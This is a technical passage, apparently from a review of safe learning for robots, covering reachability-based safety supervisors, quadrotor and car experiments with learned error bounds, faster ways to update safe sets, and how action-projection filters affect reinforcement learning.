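The car example shows why this helps. Its value function, V = distance − v²/9, assumes that the brakes deliver at least 4.5 m/s². Suppose the last 2 m before the wall are gravel, where the brakes deliver only 3 m/s². If the supervisor brakes at V = 0, the car reaches the gravel at 4.2 m/s and hits the wall at about 2.4 m/s. On the surface V = 3, the car is always at least 3 m from the wall, so the 4.5 m/s² bound holds everywhere on that surface. A car that brakes there stops 3 m from the wall, before it reaches the gravel.

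But the supervisor cannot choose the right surface in advance, because the location of the gravel is unknown. In 2014 Akametalu and colleagues computed a *reliability margin*, which is 1 when the measured error is at the centre of the bound, 0 at its edge and negative outside. Once the margin dropped to 0.1, the supervisor made the level surface through the current state its new boundary. With a bound of ±0.6, for example, an error of 0.55 gives a margin of 0.08 and triggers the change. *Provably Correct Learning* (Akametalu, 2017) presents this as a nested family of candidate unsafe sets. The supervisor starts with the smallest, expands it to include the current state whenever the measured error discredits the model, and starts over after the next recomputation.

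Under this rule, the boundary can move inwards but cannot move back out until a new model arrives. The later test based on λ keeps no record of earlier drops in confidence and returns control to the learner as soon as confidence recovers. It therefore restricts the learner less, but the vehicle may approach the same bad region repeatedly.

Fisac and colleagues also describe a *global* test, which estimates the probability of the condition in the proof directly:

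γ(x) = P( for some α between 0 and V(x), the error lies within the bound at every state where V = α, given all data so far )

The supervisor overrides the learner when γ falls to a chosen threshold. If γ is 90% at that point, the safe action can keep the system in the constraint set forever with at least 90% probability, whereas the local test covers only the next moment. Retreating to states with a higher V tends to raise γ, because it adds candidate surfaces.

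Computing it is difficult because a surface contains infinitely many states. The program has to check a sample of points, and the numerical methods that Fisac and colleagues cite can handle only about 25 at a time. Dividing 25 points among several surfaces gives a poor estimate. Fisac and colleagues suggest evaluating each surface separately with 25 points and taking the best result, which gives a lower bound on γ, but this is still slow for a robot with a small on-board computer.

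A joint probability is also much harder to keep high. If the errors at 25 points were independent, 95% intervals would hold at all of them only 28% of the time. Errors at neighbouring points are correlated, which raises this figure, but the probability that the intervals hold over a whole surface is still lower than the probability at a single state.

For these reasons, the flights used only the local test. This test does not search for a correct surface, but if one exists below the current value of V, the safe action will hold the system there, which makes the local guarantee a lasting one.

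### Ten seconds of data, then twenty

The second flight used the same task, Pelican quadrotor and initial error bound as the first, but the learner started from hand-tuned settings.

After 10 seconds, the program fitted its first Gaussian process, and at about 12 seconds the supervisor switched to the new safe set, which was considerably larger than the original. Soon afterwards, the measured errors repeatedly came close to the edge of the new bound. Several times, confidence fell below the threshold and the supervisor applied the safe action, which moved the vehicle to states with a higher V. This kept the vehicle from descending towards the floor, even though the new safe set would have allowed it.

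The program then fitted a second model to the first 20 seconds of data. The resulting safe set was larger than the original but smaller than the one based on 10 seconds of data. With this set, the vehicle went back to following the reference down to low altitude, with no further overrides for lack of confidence.

Fisac and colleagues conclude that a system can refine its safe set without every intermediate set being conservative. They point out that the quadrotor's trajectory left the original safe set but stayed inside the final one throughout, even before the program had computed it. This is reassuring, but the final set comes from the same flight's data. The true safe set was unknown, so the flight cannot show how close the final estimate came to it.

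The measurements suggest that the 10-second set's bound was too narrow near the floor, but no one flew that set without the check, so whether the vehicle would have crashed is unknown.

Akametalu and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2014 with the ratchet rule, on a 60-second reference trajectory that they had designed to violate the constraints. After a first run with a conservative bound, the learned set was too large. Five seconds into the second run, the measured error neared the edge of the bound and the supervisor shrank the allowed region, and later shrank it several more times. The model fitted after that run gave a set between the first two in size. So two versions of the check caught an oversized set on real hardware, though both tests came from the same group and involved the vertical motion of the same kind of quadrotor.

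### The fan

The third flight tested how the check handled a change in the environment. It used a Hummingbird, a quadrotor lighter and more agile than the Pelican but more sensitive to wind. The error bound was ±2 m/s², which easily covered the model's error in still air. The team switched off recomputation of the safe set, so only the check could respond to new data. The vehicle followed a slow up-and-down wave while the learner tuned its controller.

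At about 45 seconds, the team switched on a fan on the ground. It blew sideways and slightly upwards at the vehicle, so its effect grew as the vehicle descended. The on-board controller had to work harder to keep the vehicle level and in place, which disturbed the vertical motion in a way the model did not include.

When the team flew the test without the check, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly, and it did so again the next time the reference trajectory took it low. With the check, confidence dropped as the quadrotor descended into the airflow, the supervisor overrode the learner, and the quadrotor stayed out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

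This comparison is more informative than the second flight because the same supervisor failed without the check. The 2014 experiments include a similar comparison. Akametalu and colleagues gave the supervisor a bound ten times narrower than before, so the model was wrong everywhere. Without the check, the vehicle hit the ground twice in succession. When the check was used, the supervisor kept shrinking the allowed region until the vehicle was confined to the state with the highest V on the grid, where it stayed until the program had computed a better model. The learner could do almost nothing while it waited, but the vehicle did not crash.

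Fisac and colleagues call the fan flight strong evidence that the local test is an effective best-effort approach in more general conditions. That seems too strong a claim for one flight with the test and one without. A single flight without a crash would be unsurprising even if the system crashed half the time. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one flight in a hundred ends in a crash would take about 300 flights in a row without one. The two flights do show that a supervisor with a formal guarantee can let a real vehicle hit the ground when the bound it relies on is false, and that a local test that needs little computation can prevent this in at least one such case.

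The conditions were also favourable. The vehicle was descending slowly, and the airflow strengthened gradually towards the floor, so it met a mild disturbance before a dangerous one. Suppose full thrust normally gives a net upward acceleration of 5 m/s², and the disturbance reduces this by 3 m/s² when the bound allowed for only 2 m/s². At 0.5 m/s, the vehicle still stops within about 6 cm. At 2.8 m/s, it needs 1.96 m to stop, but the safe set allowed only 1.31 m. If the disturbance begins abruptly at that point, even an instant override cannot prevent a collision.

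The survey *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) likewise concludes that the guarantee does not cover abrupt changes outside the assumed disturbance bounds. It also warns that adjusting an alarm threshold merely to reduce interventions can conceal declining safety. A designer may be tempted to do this when the safety controller keeps overriding the learner. Another survey, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), notes that detecting an anomaly does not help once safe intervention is infeasible, and recommends giving every monitored condition a required response and a deadline. For the quadrotor, the deadline follows from the stopping distance, which grows with the square of the speed, so the response must start earlier at higher speeds.

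The fan also violated an assumption of the Gaussian process, which treats the error as a fixed function of the state. At a given height and velocity, the error was small before 45 seconds and large afterwards. If the program has one precise measurement of 0 from before and one of 3 from after, its estimate for that state is about 1.5, which is inside the bound of ±2 even though the true error is now outside it. Old data can therefore delay the override. For conditions that change slowly, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as another input to the kernel, so that recent measurements count for more. After a sudden change, the program would still need some new measurements before its estimate reflected the new error.

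### Revised sets that do not overshoot

The set from 10 seconds of data was too large because a Gaussian process can put a narrow interval around a wrong estimate. Choi, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data*, avoid this by assuming a limit on how fast the dynamics can change from state to state, known as a Lipschitz constant, L. Their method needs no other model of the system. It stores records of states xᵢ, the actions taken there and the resulting rates of change vᵢ. For any new state x, it uses the records to compute a rate at which the best recorded action is sure to raise V (or, if negative, the fastest V can fall):

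guaranteed rate = maximum over i of ( ∇V · vᵢ − L · ‖x − xᵢ‖ · ‖∇V‖ )

The first term is the rate if the system moved exactly as in record i, and the second subtracts the largest reduction that the difference between the two states could cause. Suppose a car braked at 5.5 m/s² when travelling at 10 m/s, and L limits the change in deceleration to 0.5 m/s² for each 1 m/s change in speed. At 12 m/s, the same brake command must then decelerate the car at 4.5 m/s² or more.

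If L is large enough, using this quantity in the reachability equation gives a set inside the true safe set. A new record can raise the maximum but never lower it, so the set can only grow. If L is too small, the computed set can include unsafe states, just as it can with an error bound that is too narrow.

A valid L is hard to establish from finite data, and a single value for the whole system has to cover the region where the dynamics vary most sharply. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*, replace L with a Gaussian process over the entire dynamics. Their method, unlike that of Fisac and colleagues, needs no nominal model and lets the error depend on the action as well as the state. They also choose the width of the intervals so that the true dynamics lie inside all of them at once with a stated probability.

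They compared the two methods in simulation with noise-free data, and gave the Lipschitz method a Lipschitz constant computed from the true dynamics. On a system with randomly chosen polynomial dynamics and 50 observations, the Lipschitz method recovered 11.4% of the true safe set. At 90% confidence, the Gaussian process method recovered 92.4% with one kernel and 57.0% with one that allows rougher functions. The amount recovered depended heavily on the kernel, but every computed set stayed inside the true one.

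On their other test system, which they drew from the Gaussian process, the Gaussian process's advantage over the Lipschitz method depended on what the guarantee covered. The Lipschitz method recovered 51.3%. At 99.9% confidence, the Gaussian process recovered 68.3% when the guarantee covered only the solver's grid points. With the wider intervals needed to cover every state and action in between, it recovered 48.7%, slightly less than the Lipschitz method.

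Choi and colleagues also tested how their method expands a safe set on a simulated XV-15, an aircraft whose rotors tilt forward as it moves from hovering to cruising. They started from a small region in which a known controller could hold the aircraft, then let it explore inside each computed set to collect data for the next. After 20 rounds, with a total of 430 simulated one-second flights, the method had verified 51.6% of the true safe set. Every computed set stayed inside the true one, and no flight violated a constraint. But the aircraft has three state variables, one more than the quadrotor, and each round of computation took around 40 minutes on a powerful graphics card, for a total of about 13 hours.

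## Can the safety analysis be updated fast enough?

The XV-15 computation took 13 hours for an aircraft with three state variables, and a realistic flight model has many more. A quadrotor that moves freely in space needs about twelve, for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rates. Fisac and colleagues could recompute their safe set mid-flight because they modeled only the vehicle's height and vertical speed. Updating the safe set of a larger system while it runs requires some kind of shortcut, which may invalidate the safety guarantee.

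### What a grid costs

A grid solver stores V at every grid point, and each new state variable multiplies the number of points. Suppose a solver uses 100 points per variable and four bytes per point, and needs two seconds for two variables. If the work per point stays the same, the costs are:

| State variables | Grid points | Memory for V | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 thousand | 40 kB | 2 seconds |
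| 4 | 100 million | 400 MB | 5.6 hours |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 4 TB | 6.3 years |

Reported limits fit this pattern. Shih and colleagues cite a four-variable computation that took three days, and they consider exact solutions intractable above five variables. Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, also put the limit at about five, but they found an exact method that avoids this limit for systems that split into parts that don't affect each other. Three independent pairs of variables need 30,000 points in total instead of a trillion. A robot arm doesn't split like this, because moving one joint pushes on the others.

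Faster hardware has helped a lot with small systems. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) reports solving a three-variable collision problem in 9 milliseconds on a single graphics card, with 51 points per variable, and a four-variable pursuit problem in 16 milliseconds, with 31 points per variable. At these speeds, the reachability step should no longer be too slow for a model as simple as the vertical quadrotor.

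The growth itself has not changed. When Weekly and Bayen refined the four-variable grid from 31 to 51 points per variable, the time rose from 16 to 222 milliseconds. That is about 14 times as long for 7 times as many points, because a finer grid also requires shorter time steps. With six variables at 51 points each, one copy of V would need 70 GB, but their card had 20 GB. They write of their solver that "we only move the constants", and they recommend decomposition or learned approximations for more than four variables.

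### Driving with the wrong friction

Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, measured how dangerous an outdated analysis can be for a simulated car near the limit of its tyres' grip. Their safety filter takes the road's friction coefficient as an input, so they could deliberately give it a wrong value.

Friction limits how hard a car can brake or corner. At 20 m/s, a car braking at the limit needs about 22 m to stop if the friction coefficient is 0.92, and 28 m if it is 0.72. When the filter used the true value of 0.92, the car stayed on the track in all 30 runs. It left the track in 43% of runs when the assumed value was 0.2 too high, and in roughly 90% when it was 0.3 too high.

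At this friction level, assuming too little friction was almost as harmful as assuming too much. Violations occurred in 40% of runs when the assumed value was 0.2 too low, and again in about 90% when it was 0.3 too low. The pessimistic error bounds discussed so far only restricted the learner, but a low friction value could cause violations because this filter assumed that one value, not every value down to some worst case. It therefore intervened with commands suited to a car with less grip, which could take a car with more grip off the track. On a slippery road, assuming too much friction was clearly worse. When the true coefficient was 0.72, assuming 0.92 led to violations in 73% of runs, compared with 17% for assuming 0.52.

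### Checking only the current state

Shih and colleagues avoid the grid by computing the safety value only for the robot's current state. Before the robot starts work, they use reinforcement learning in simulation to train a safety policy to stay as far from obstacles as possible. The policy's inputs are the state and the robot's uncertain physical parameters, such as the mass at the tip of an arm. They vary those parameters during training, so one policy covers many versions of the robot.

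During operation, the robot's computer keeps a range of plausible parameter values. If the current estimate of the mass is 2.2 kg with a standard deviation of 0.1, the range runs from 2.0 to 2.4 kg. At every time step, the computer picks a set P of masses from this range and simulates the safety policy forward from the current state for each of them:

V(x) = min over p in P, min over t ≤ T, of l(xₜ)

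Here l is the safety margin and xₜ is the simulated state after t steps with mass p. The supervisor applies its usual rule, with the safety policy as the override and a small positive threshold instead of zero. The robot's measured motion then updates the mass estimate, which usually narrows the range of possible masses.

Simulating 100 steps for each of 20 masses would take 2,000 steps in total. An extra state variable makes each step slightly slower to compute but doesn't increase the number of steps.

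The guarantee still partly holds. The best possible policy does at least as well as the learned one, so the computed value can't exceed the true one as long as the true mass is among those simulated. A poorly trained policy therefore makes the analysis too conservative. But mass is continuous, and the true mass will usually lie between two simulated ones. Shih (2021), in *Safety Methods for Robotic Systems*, acknowledges that the estimate is then no longer guaranteed to be conservative. The simulation also stops after T steps, so it can miss a crash that happens later. Finally, the training assumes a known danger zone, so an unexpected obstacle would require a new policy.

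A simulated car shows why the updates matter. Its true speed was 2.0 m/s, but its model used 1.8 m/s. A filter that relied on the wrong speed turned the car too late, and it hit an obstacle. A filter that kept a wide range of possible speeds prevented a collision, but made the car swerve so early that it missed its goal. When the filter used data to narrow the range, the car avoided the obstacle and reached the goal.

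Shih and colleagues then ran 200 simulated trials for each of several larger systems and compared their method with a filter that kept a fixed, inaccurate parameter. From random starting states, both avoided the obstacle in more than 90% of trials. The difference showed when the robots started in difficult positions. These are the results with the larger of two levels of parameter error:

| System | State variables | Obstacle avoided, fixed parameter | Obstacle avoided, updated range |
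|---|---|---|---|
| Two-link arm | 4 | 85% | 99.5% |
| Three-link arm | 6 | 27.5% | 39.5% |
| Three-link arm with damped joints | 6 | 64.5% | 87% |
| Quadrotor | 8 | 85% | 95% |

Updating helped in every row, but the undamped three-link arm still hit the obstacle in about six out of ten trials, from starting states that were supposed to be safe. Shih and colleagues say damping improved the results because it makes a good safety policy easier to learn. If that is right, the undamped arm's weak point was its policy, which better knowledge of the mass could not have fixed.

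They also added the safety value as a constraint to a program that planned how a two-link arm should reach a goal. Over 100 runs, collisions fell from 21% to 4%, and the arm reached its goal in 93% of runs instead of 77%. However, calculating the safety value once took 0.17 seconds on average, longer than the simulated arm's 0.1-second time step. A simulation can pause until the calculation finishes, but a real arm would keep moving.

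### One value function for many conditions

In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), Sahin and colleagues do the heavy computation in advance for a range of conditions. They explain that a value function normally applies to only one environment, because its definition includes the obstacles. If the value function were computed on a grid, friction would have to be added as another variable, and using 100 friction values would multiply the computation by 100.

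They train a neural network instead, because the car model's eight state variables alone are too many for a grid. The network's inputs are the car's state, a friction coefficient between 0.4 and 2.0, a setting for the size of the model error, and the shape of the track edges over the next 254 m. Training works backwards from a 12-second horizon in half-second stages.

When the road gets slippery, the car only has to update the friction input and doesn't need to retrain anything. Its computer generates 129 candidate actions, including the one the driver asked for, and predicts the state each would lead to. It uses the network to compute the value, V, of each state, then picks the acceptable action closest to the driver's. An action is acceptable if it doesn't lower V too quickly or make it negative. If none qualifies, a recovery policy trained along with the network takes over.

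Another program has to supply the friction value. The team chose it in these tests, so the method counts as learning for safety only when combined with a friction estimate based on data. The results with wrong friction values suggest that the estimate should be within about 0.1 of the true value.

With the general network and the correct friction value, the simulated car never left any of 11 tracks that were absent from training, at six friction values from 0.4 to 2.0. A network trained only for a friction of 0.92 failed in every run at 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.92, the car drove on average only 0.09 m/s slower with the general network than with networks trained on each test track.

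The team also put the filter on a full-size car and told a professional driver to try to leave the track. The car stayed on the track in every session, at speeds of up to 20.8 m/s, and the filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time. The constraint applied only to the car's centre of gravity, so a wheel could cross the line without counting as a violation. The team tested assumed friction coefficients from 0.80 to 1.00 on a surface with a coefficient of 0.92, but did not test 0.72 or 1.12, where failures began in simulation.

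This shortcut loses the formal guarantee. A neural network can overestimate V in untested states, and Sahin and colleagues describe theirs as uncertified. Statistical methods can bound such errors for one fixed problem, but extending them to a continuous range of conditions needs further work. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) sets a stricter target for robots among round obstacles that change after training. The learned value should never exceed the true one, so that any error makes the robot more cautious.

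### Repairing a value function during operation

A small change in the surroundings usually leaves most of a value function correct. Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, use this to save time. Their method, RefineCBF, starts from an approximate function h, which can be a trained neural network, a formula designed by hand or simply the distance to the nearest obstacle. It then improves h on a grid in repeated passes:

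new h(x) = min { l(x), h(x) + Δ · max_u min_d ∇h · f(x, u, d) }

where Δ is a short time step. This is the usual reachability calculation with a better starting point. If an obstacle appears, l changes and the next pass continues from the current h. In the hardware tests, the filter issued commands 50 times a second using the latest version of h, and a new version arrived two to five times a second.

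A faster variant, HJ-Patch, updates only the cells near the edge of the safe set where the value is still falling. It suits a learned function that is mostly right but has a few dangerous gaps, and it can run on an ordinary processor. It can only remove states from the safe set, so it can't add the freed space when an obstacle disappears.

Once further passes stop changing h, its safe set is invariant up to the accuracy of the grid, even if the starting function was unsafe. The basic version gives no guarantee before that point. A more cautious version first shrinks the set until it is invariant, then lets it grow, so no pass adds a state falsely marked safe.

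But the robot may already be in a state that has just become unsafe, as Tonkens and colleagues point out. Even an instant update may then come too late, for example when an abrupt disturbance hits the robot near the floor. Real updates take time, and at two to five per second, a car moving at 10 m/s travels 2 to 5 m between updates.

They tested the method on real robots, each time against a version that did not receive the new information:

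- A ground robot had its path blocked when the team knocked over a stack of blocks. With updates it backed away and found another route, and without them it hit the fallen block. The outcome was highly consistent across five trials.
- A quadrotor met an obstacle hidden behind another one. It avoided the obstacle in all ten flights with updates and hit it in all ten without.
- A quadrotor flew through a narrow passage with a fan inside. It got through in nine of ten flights with updates and in none without.

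A robot can be expected to hit an obstacle that its filter doesn't account for, so these tests mainly show how much harm an outdated analysis can do. The simulations included a stronger comparison, in which a ground robot discovered obstacles as it drove. Recomputing the value function from scratch was too slow and led to collisions, while HJ-Patch kept the robot safe in nine of ten runs. Weekly and Bayen's faster solver came out nine months later and might narrow that gap, since both groups worked with up to four state variables.

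The fan test also differs from the one by Fisac and colleagues, in which the program had to infer from the vehicle's motion that its model was wrong. In this test, the team had already measured error bounds for different fan speeds, and a simulated flow sensor reported the wind. The flights therefore tested how quickly the method can recompute a safe set, but not how quickly it can learn a new bound.

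### Changing the proof along with the model

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, replace the grid with formulas. Each of their models consists of equations of motion, a controller and a proof that the controller keeps the system safe if the equations are right. A theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, verifies the result. For a braking car, the proof relies on the condition

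distance to obstacle > v² / 2B

where B is the braking strength. With B = 4.5 m/s², the right-hand side is the familiar v²/9. The formula covers every speed and distance at once, so there are no grid points to store.

Changing the equations would normally invalidate the proof, so Fulton and Platzer introduce *verification-preserving model updates*, programs that modify the equations, the controller and the proof together. The simplest one replaces an unknown constant such as B with a measured value. Others add a disturbance to the equations, or make a stationary obstacle move in a circle and adjust the controller so that the system keeps its distance from the whole circle.

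Constructing proofs takes time, so engineers would usually do it in advance and give the learner a set of candidate models. During operation, the learner's computer only has to evaluate two formulas for each model. The first checks whether the model's controller permits a proposed action, and the second checks whether the latest observed motion is consistent with the model. The computer discards any model that fails the second check, and the learner may take only actions that every remaining model permits.

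For example, suppose there are three candidate models of a car, with maximum braking of 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5 m/s². At 10 m/s, the learner must initially leave 11.1 m for stopping, the distance needed with the weakest brakes. It then brakes at half strength at a safe distance from the wall and measures a deceleration of 2.75 m/s². Only the middle model predicts this, so the learner rules out the other two and the required distance falls to 9.1 m. Fulton and Platzer also describe a version of the algorithm that prioritizes permitted actions that would rule out at least one model.

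The method was tested on simulated adaptive cruise control, in which a car has to keep its distance from the one ahead. An unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration and could change between training episodes. Over 1,000 episodes, the method had no safety violations. An earlier method based on a single model had 204 crashes and earned less reward.

The safety guarantee holds fully through the updates as long as one of the initial models is accurate and some action is always acceptable to all remaining models. The theorem predicts the zero in the experiment under those conditions, since the unknown factor was among the possibilities the method allowed for. The result is still a useful check on the software, because the researchers translated the safety conditions into Python by hand.

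If no initial model is accurate, a wrong model can permit a dangerous action before any observation contradicts it. Observations may also eventually rule out every model. The published algorithm permits an action if all remaining models permit it, so with none left it would permit every action. An engineer would have to add a rule for that case, such as braking to a stop, but would have no model left with which to prove the rule safe.

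## What does projecting actions do to learning?

A reachability supervisor usually replaces an unsafe proposal with the action that raises V fastest, which for the car is full braking. Many learning systems instead use *projection*, a smaller correction that executes the safe action closest to the proposed one. Suppose the car would stay in the safe set at any acceleration up to 1 m/s², and the learner proposes 3. A projecting filter executes 1, while the supervisor would command −6. The ride is smoother with projection, and the learner keeps some influence over the car. But the reward results from an action the learner did not propose, and some ways of training with such a filter work much worse than others.

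### A small optimization problem

At every step, the filter solves

a = argmin_b ½‖b − u‖², subject to s(x, b) ≤ 0

where u is the proposed action, a is the executed one, and s is a function that is at most zero for the safe actions in state x. A reachability analysis can supply this function, and so can a barrier function or a planner. A safe proposal passes unchanged. Projection itself does not look ahead, so s has to exclude actions that lead to a dead end.

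Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, introduced a simple version called the *safety layer*. They train a small neural network to predict how an action changes a measured quantity that must stay below a limit, such as a position or a temperature:

next value ≈ current value + g(x)·u

The network's output g(x) gives the effect of each component of the action. Because the prediction is linear in the action, the projection needs only a few lines of arithmetic, provided no more than one limit matters at a time:

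a = u − λ·g(x), with λ = max { 0, (current value + g(x)·u − limit) / ‖g(x)‖² }

For example, suppose a ball is at position 0.85 with a limit of 0.9, and g is 0.1 because each velocity command lasts 0.1 seconds. A proposed velocity of 2 would move the ball to 1.05. The formula gives λ = 15 and an executed velocity of 0.5, which moves the ball exactly to 0.9.

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks, two with a ball in a box and two with a spaceship between walls. With the layer, the learner never violated a constraint in ten training runs per task. When they instead penalized the learner for going near the walls, a significant share of episodes ended in violations at every penalty margin they tried. On the spaceship tasks, the learner converged only with the layer. Every collision ended the episode, and the ship earned a reward only at the target, so an unprotected learner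 rarely got far enough to learn anything.

The count of zero violations excludes any that occurred while collecting the layer's training data, which came from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. An episode ended if the object crossed a boundary. The layer also predicts only one step ahead, so it could treat the car doing 80 km/h one metre from the curb as safe. Dalal and colleagues handled momentum by starting corrections slightly before the object reached the wall, which was enough for their slow-moving objects.

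*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) looks further ahead by training a network to predict whether a four-legged robot will stay up over the next several steps. It then uses a similar projection formula to keep that prediction from dropping too fast. In simulation, the robot fell less often when pushed and on rough ground. Longer horizons caught failures that developed slowly, but they made the network harder to train and sometimes too cautious. The network learns from recorded falls, so its training is not safe learning as defined here.

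### Where to put the filter during training

Many reinforcement learning programs for continuous actions train two functions together. The *actor* is the policy. The *critic* estimates q, the total future reward that follows from taking a given action in a given state. The program then changes the actor's parameters θ in the direction that raises the critic's estimate:

direction of change = (∂u/∂θ) · (∂q/∂u)

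One way to add projection is to treat the filter as part of the environment. The critic then estimates the value of proposing u, including the effect of any correction the filter makes, and the learning algorithm needs no changes. *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (2023) calls this approach "surprisingly effective". It also takes little compute, because the program solves the projection only while collecting data.

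The alternative is to treat the filter as the last layer of the policy. The critic then estimates the value of the executed action a, and the chain rule adds a factor for the filter:

direction of change = (∂u/∂θ) · (∂a/∂u) · (∂q/∂a)

The middle factor measures how the executed action responds to a small change in the proposal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) shows that a program that evaluates executed actions but omits this factor generally biases its parameter updates.

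Gros and colleagues found a simpler correction for policies that sample each action from a distribution. The update uses the probability of the *proposed* action and the reward that followed the *executed* one. The probability of the executed action would be awkward to use because the filter maps many different proposals to the same points on the boundary.

Gros and colleagues also found a problem with projection in Q-learning, in which a program learns the values of actions and then picks the best one. Projection replaces that action with the nearest safe one, which may not be the best safe action. Suppose a wheeled robot has to follow a circle of radius 1.5 m, and its best action is a speed of 3 m/s with a turn rate of 2 radians per second. If the safe speed limit is 1 m/s, projection cuts the speed but keeps the turn rate, so the robot turns in a circle of radius 0.5 m. The right action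 is a speed of 1 m/s with a turn rate of 0.67 radians per second. Gros and colleagues recommend choosing the best action from the safe ones instead of projecting.

### The signal that projection removes

If accelerations up to 1 are safe, the filter changes proposals of 3 and 5 to 1. The car moves the same way and earns the same reward, so the learner has no reason to prefer 3, although 3 is closer to being safe. This is harmless if 1 is the best acceleration and the filter stays in place. But if the best acceleration is 0.5, a learner that proposes 3 needs to reduce its proposal, and small reductions don't change the reward.

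Random exploration helps only if it reaches the safe actions. If the learner's proposals vary around 3 with a standard deviation of 1, about one in 44 falls below 1 and lets the learner find out what a gentler acceleration would do. If they vary around 5 with the same standard deviation, only about one in 30,000 falls below 1.

With two action components, projection removes only part of the signal. Suppose an action is safe when its first component is at most 1. The filter changes a proposal of (3, 2) to (1, 2). Changing the 3 slightly has no effect on the executed action, while changing the 2 has its full effect, so the derivative is

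∂a/∂u = [ 0 0 ; 0 1 ]

with a semicolon between the rows. If the critic's slope at the executed action is (−4, 1), lowering the first component would help most. After multiplication by this matrix, only (0, 1) is left, and the learner adjusts the second component alone.

The same happens at any flat boundary. If n is the direction straight across it, as a vector of length one, Gros and colleagues' result reduces to

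∂a/∂u = I − n·nᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. This matrix keeps every change along the boundary and removes every change across it. At a corner where two boundaries meet, a two-component action loses both directions. A curved boundary can also weaken the signal along it. If the safe actions form a disc of radius 1, for example, a proposal at distance 4 from the centre keeps only a quarter of the sideways signal.

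*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls the merging of different proposals *action aliasing* and shows that it affects the two training methods differently. When the filter is in the policy, its derivative always removes the gradient's component across the boundary. When the filter is in the environment, a perfect critic loses this direction too, because it would assign the same value to 3, 5 and every proposal in between. The paper notes that a real critic's errors may leave a slope where the true function is flat. An inaccurate critic can therefore help, though its slope may point the wrong way.

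### The same best result, different learning

Markgraf and colleagues prove that both methods have the same optimal value, meaning that their best policies earn the same expected reward. In both, the learner proposes an action based on the current state, the filter projects it to a safe action, and executing that action leads to the next state. The methods differ only in whether the projection counts as part of the policy or of the environment. Both also allow any safe action, because the learner can propose it.

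The theorem assumes that every state the system can reach has at least one safe action and that the set of safe actions is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Convexity makes the nearest safe action unique. A robot facing a pillar may be safe if it steers left or right but not if it goes straight ahead, so its set of safe actions is not convex. Engineers often use a smaller convex set, which here would allow the robot to steer to only one side.

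The result concerns the best possible policy, not whether training will find it. For some algorithms with random policies, including A2C, Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two methods make identical updates throughout training. These algorithms use a critic that evaluates states rather than actions, so it doesn't matter which action the program passes to it. For algorithms with deterministic policies, such as TD3, the updates differ and training can produce different policies.

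### Penalties for being corrected

The usual remedy for aliasing is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes:

new reward = reward − w·‖u − a‖²

With a weight w of 1, the penalty is 4 for a proposal of 3 and 16 for a proposal of 5, so the learner now has an incentive to move from 5 towards 3 and from 3 towards 1. But it no longer maximizes the original reward.

This works when the filter is in the environment. When the filter is in the policy, a penalty in the reward can't restore the missing direction, because the update still multiplies the critic's slope by the same derivative. One solution is to add the squared correction directly to the loss that the policy update minimizes. This pulls proposals to the boundary, but the pull falls to zero there, so it can't move them into the interior. It also doesn't account for later corrections that an action may cause.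 Markgraf and colleagues propose a *penalty critic*, a second critic that estimates the total future penalty that follows from a proposal. Its slope reaches the policy without passing through the filter's derivative.

They tested these methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilizing a quadrotor in a vertical plane, steering a point mass around three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They used both TD3 and A2C, with seven training runs per setting, each evaluated on ten random seeds. They tried four penalty weights between 0.1 and 2. The table gives the average total reward for TD3, and values closer to zero are better. The columns with a remedy report the result for the best of the four weights, and the column for the filter in the policy also uses the better of the two remedies.

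| Task | Filter in environment | Same, with penalty | Filter in policy | Same, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Putting the filter in the policy without a remedy was clearly worse on three of the four tasks, partly because several training runs never converged. With a remedy, it matched or beat the penalized environment method on all four, according to Markgraf and colleagues' statistical tests. The penalty critic did better than the simpler squared correction on three tasks but worse on the obstacle task, where the best safe actions usually lie on the boundary and reaching the interior gains little.

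These comparisons somewhat favour the remedies, because each had at least four chances to produce a good average and the plain methods had one. The results also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of around 20 points for most settings on the obstacle task.

Putting the filter in the policy also made training slower, because the program had to compute the filter's derivative for every update. Training took about 3.6 times as long on the obstacle task, 6 times as long on the pendulum, and 12 times as long on the quadrotor and building tasks. A penalty in the environment added essentially no time.

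With A2C, the two methods without remedies gave identical results, as the theory predicts. A penalty raised the pendulum score from −177 to −25 at the best weight and helped on the quadrotor, but it made little difference on the building task. On the obstacle task, the penalty lowered the score at every weight.

The weight is hard to choose, and fewer corrections do not always mean better performance. When TD3 ran the building with the filter in the environment, a weight of 1 reduced the average number of corrections per episode from 17 to zero, but the score fell from −16.1 to −23.1. On the obstacle task with A2C, the same weight increased corrections from 57 to 100, and the score fell from −19.5 to −50.2.

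### Flights with a small quadrotor

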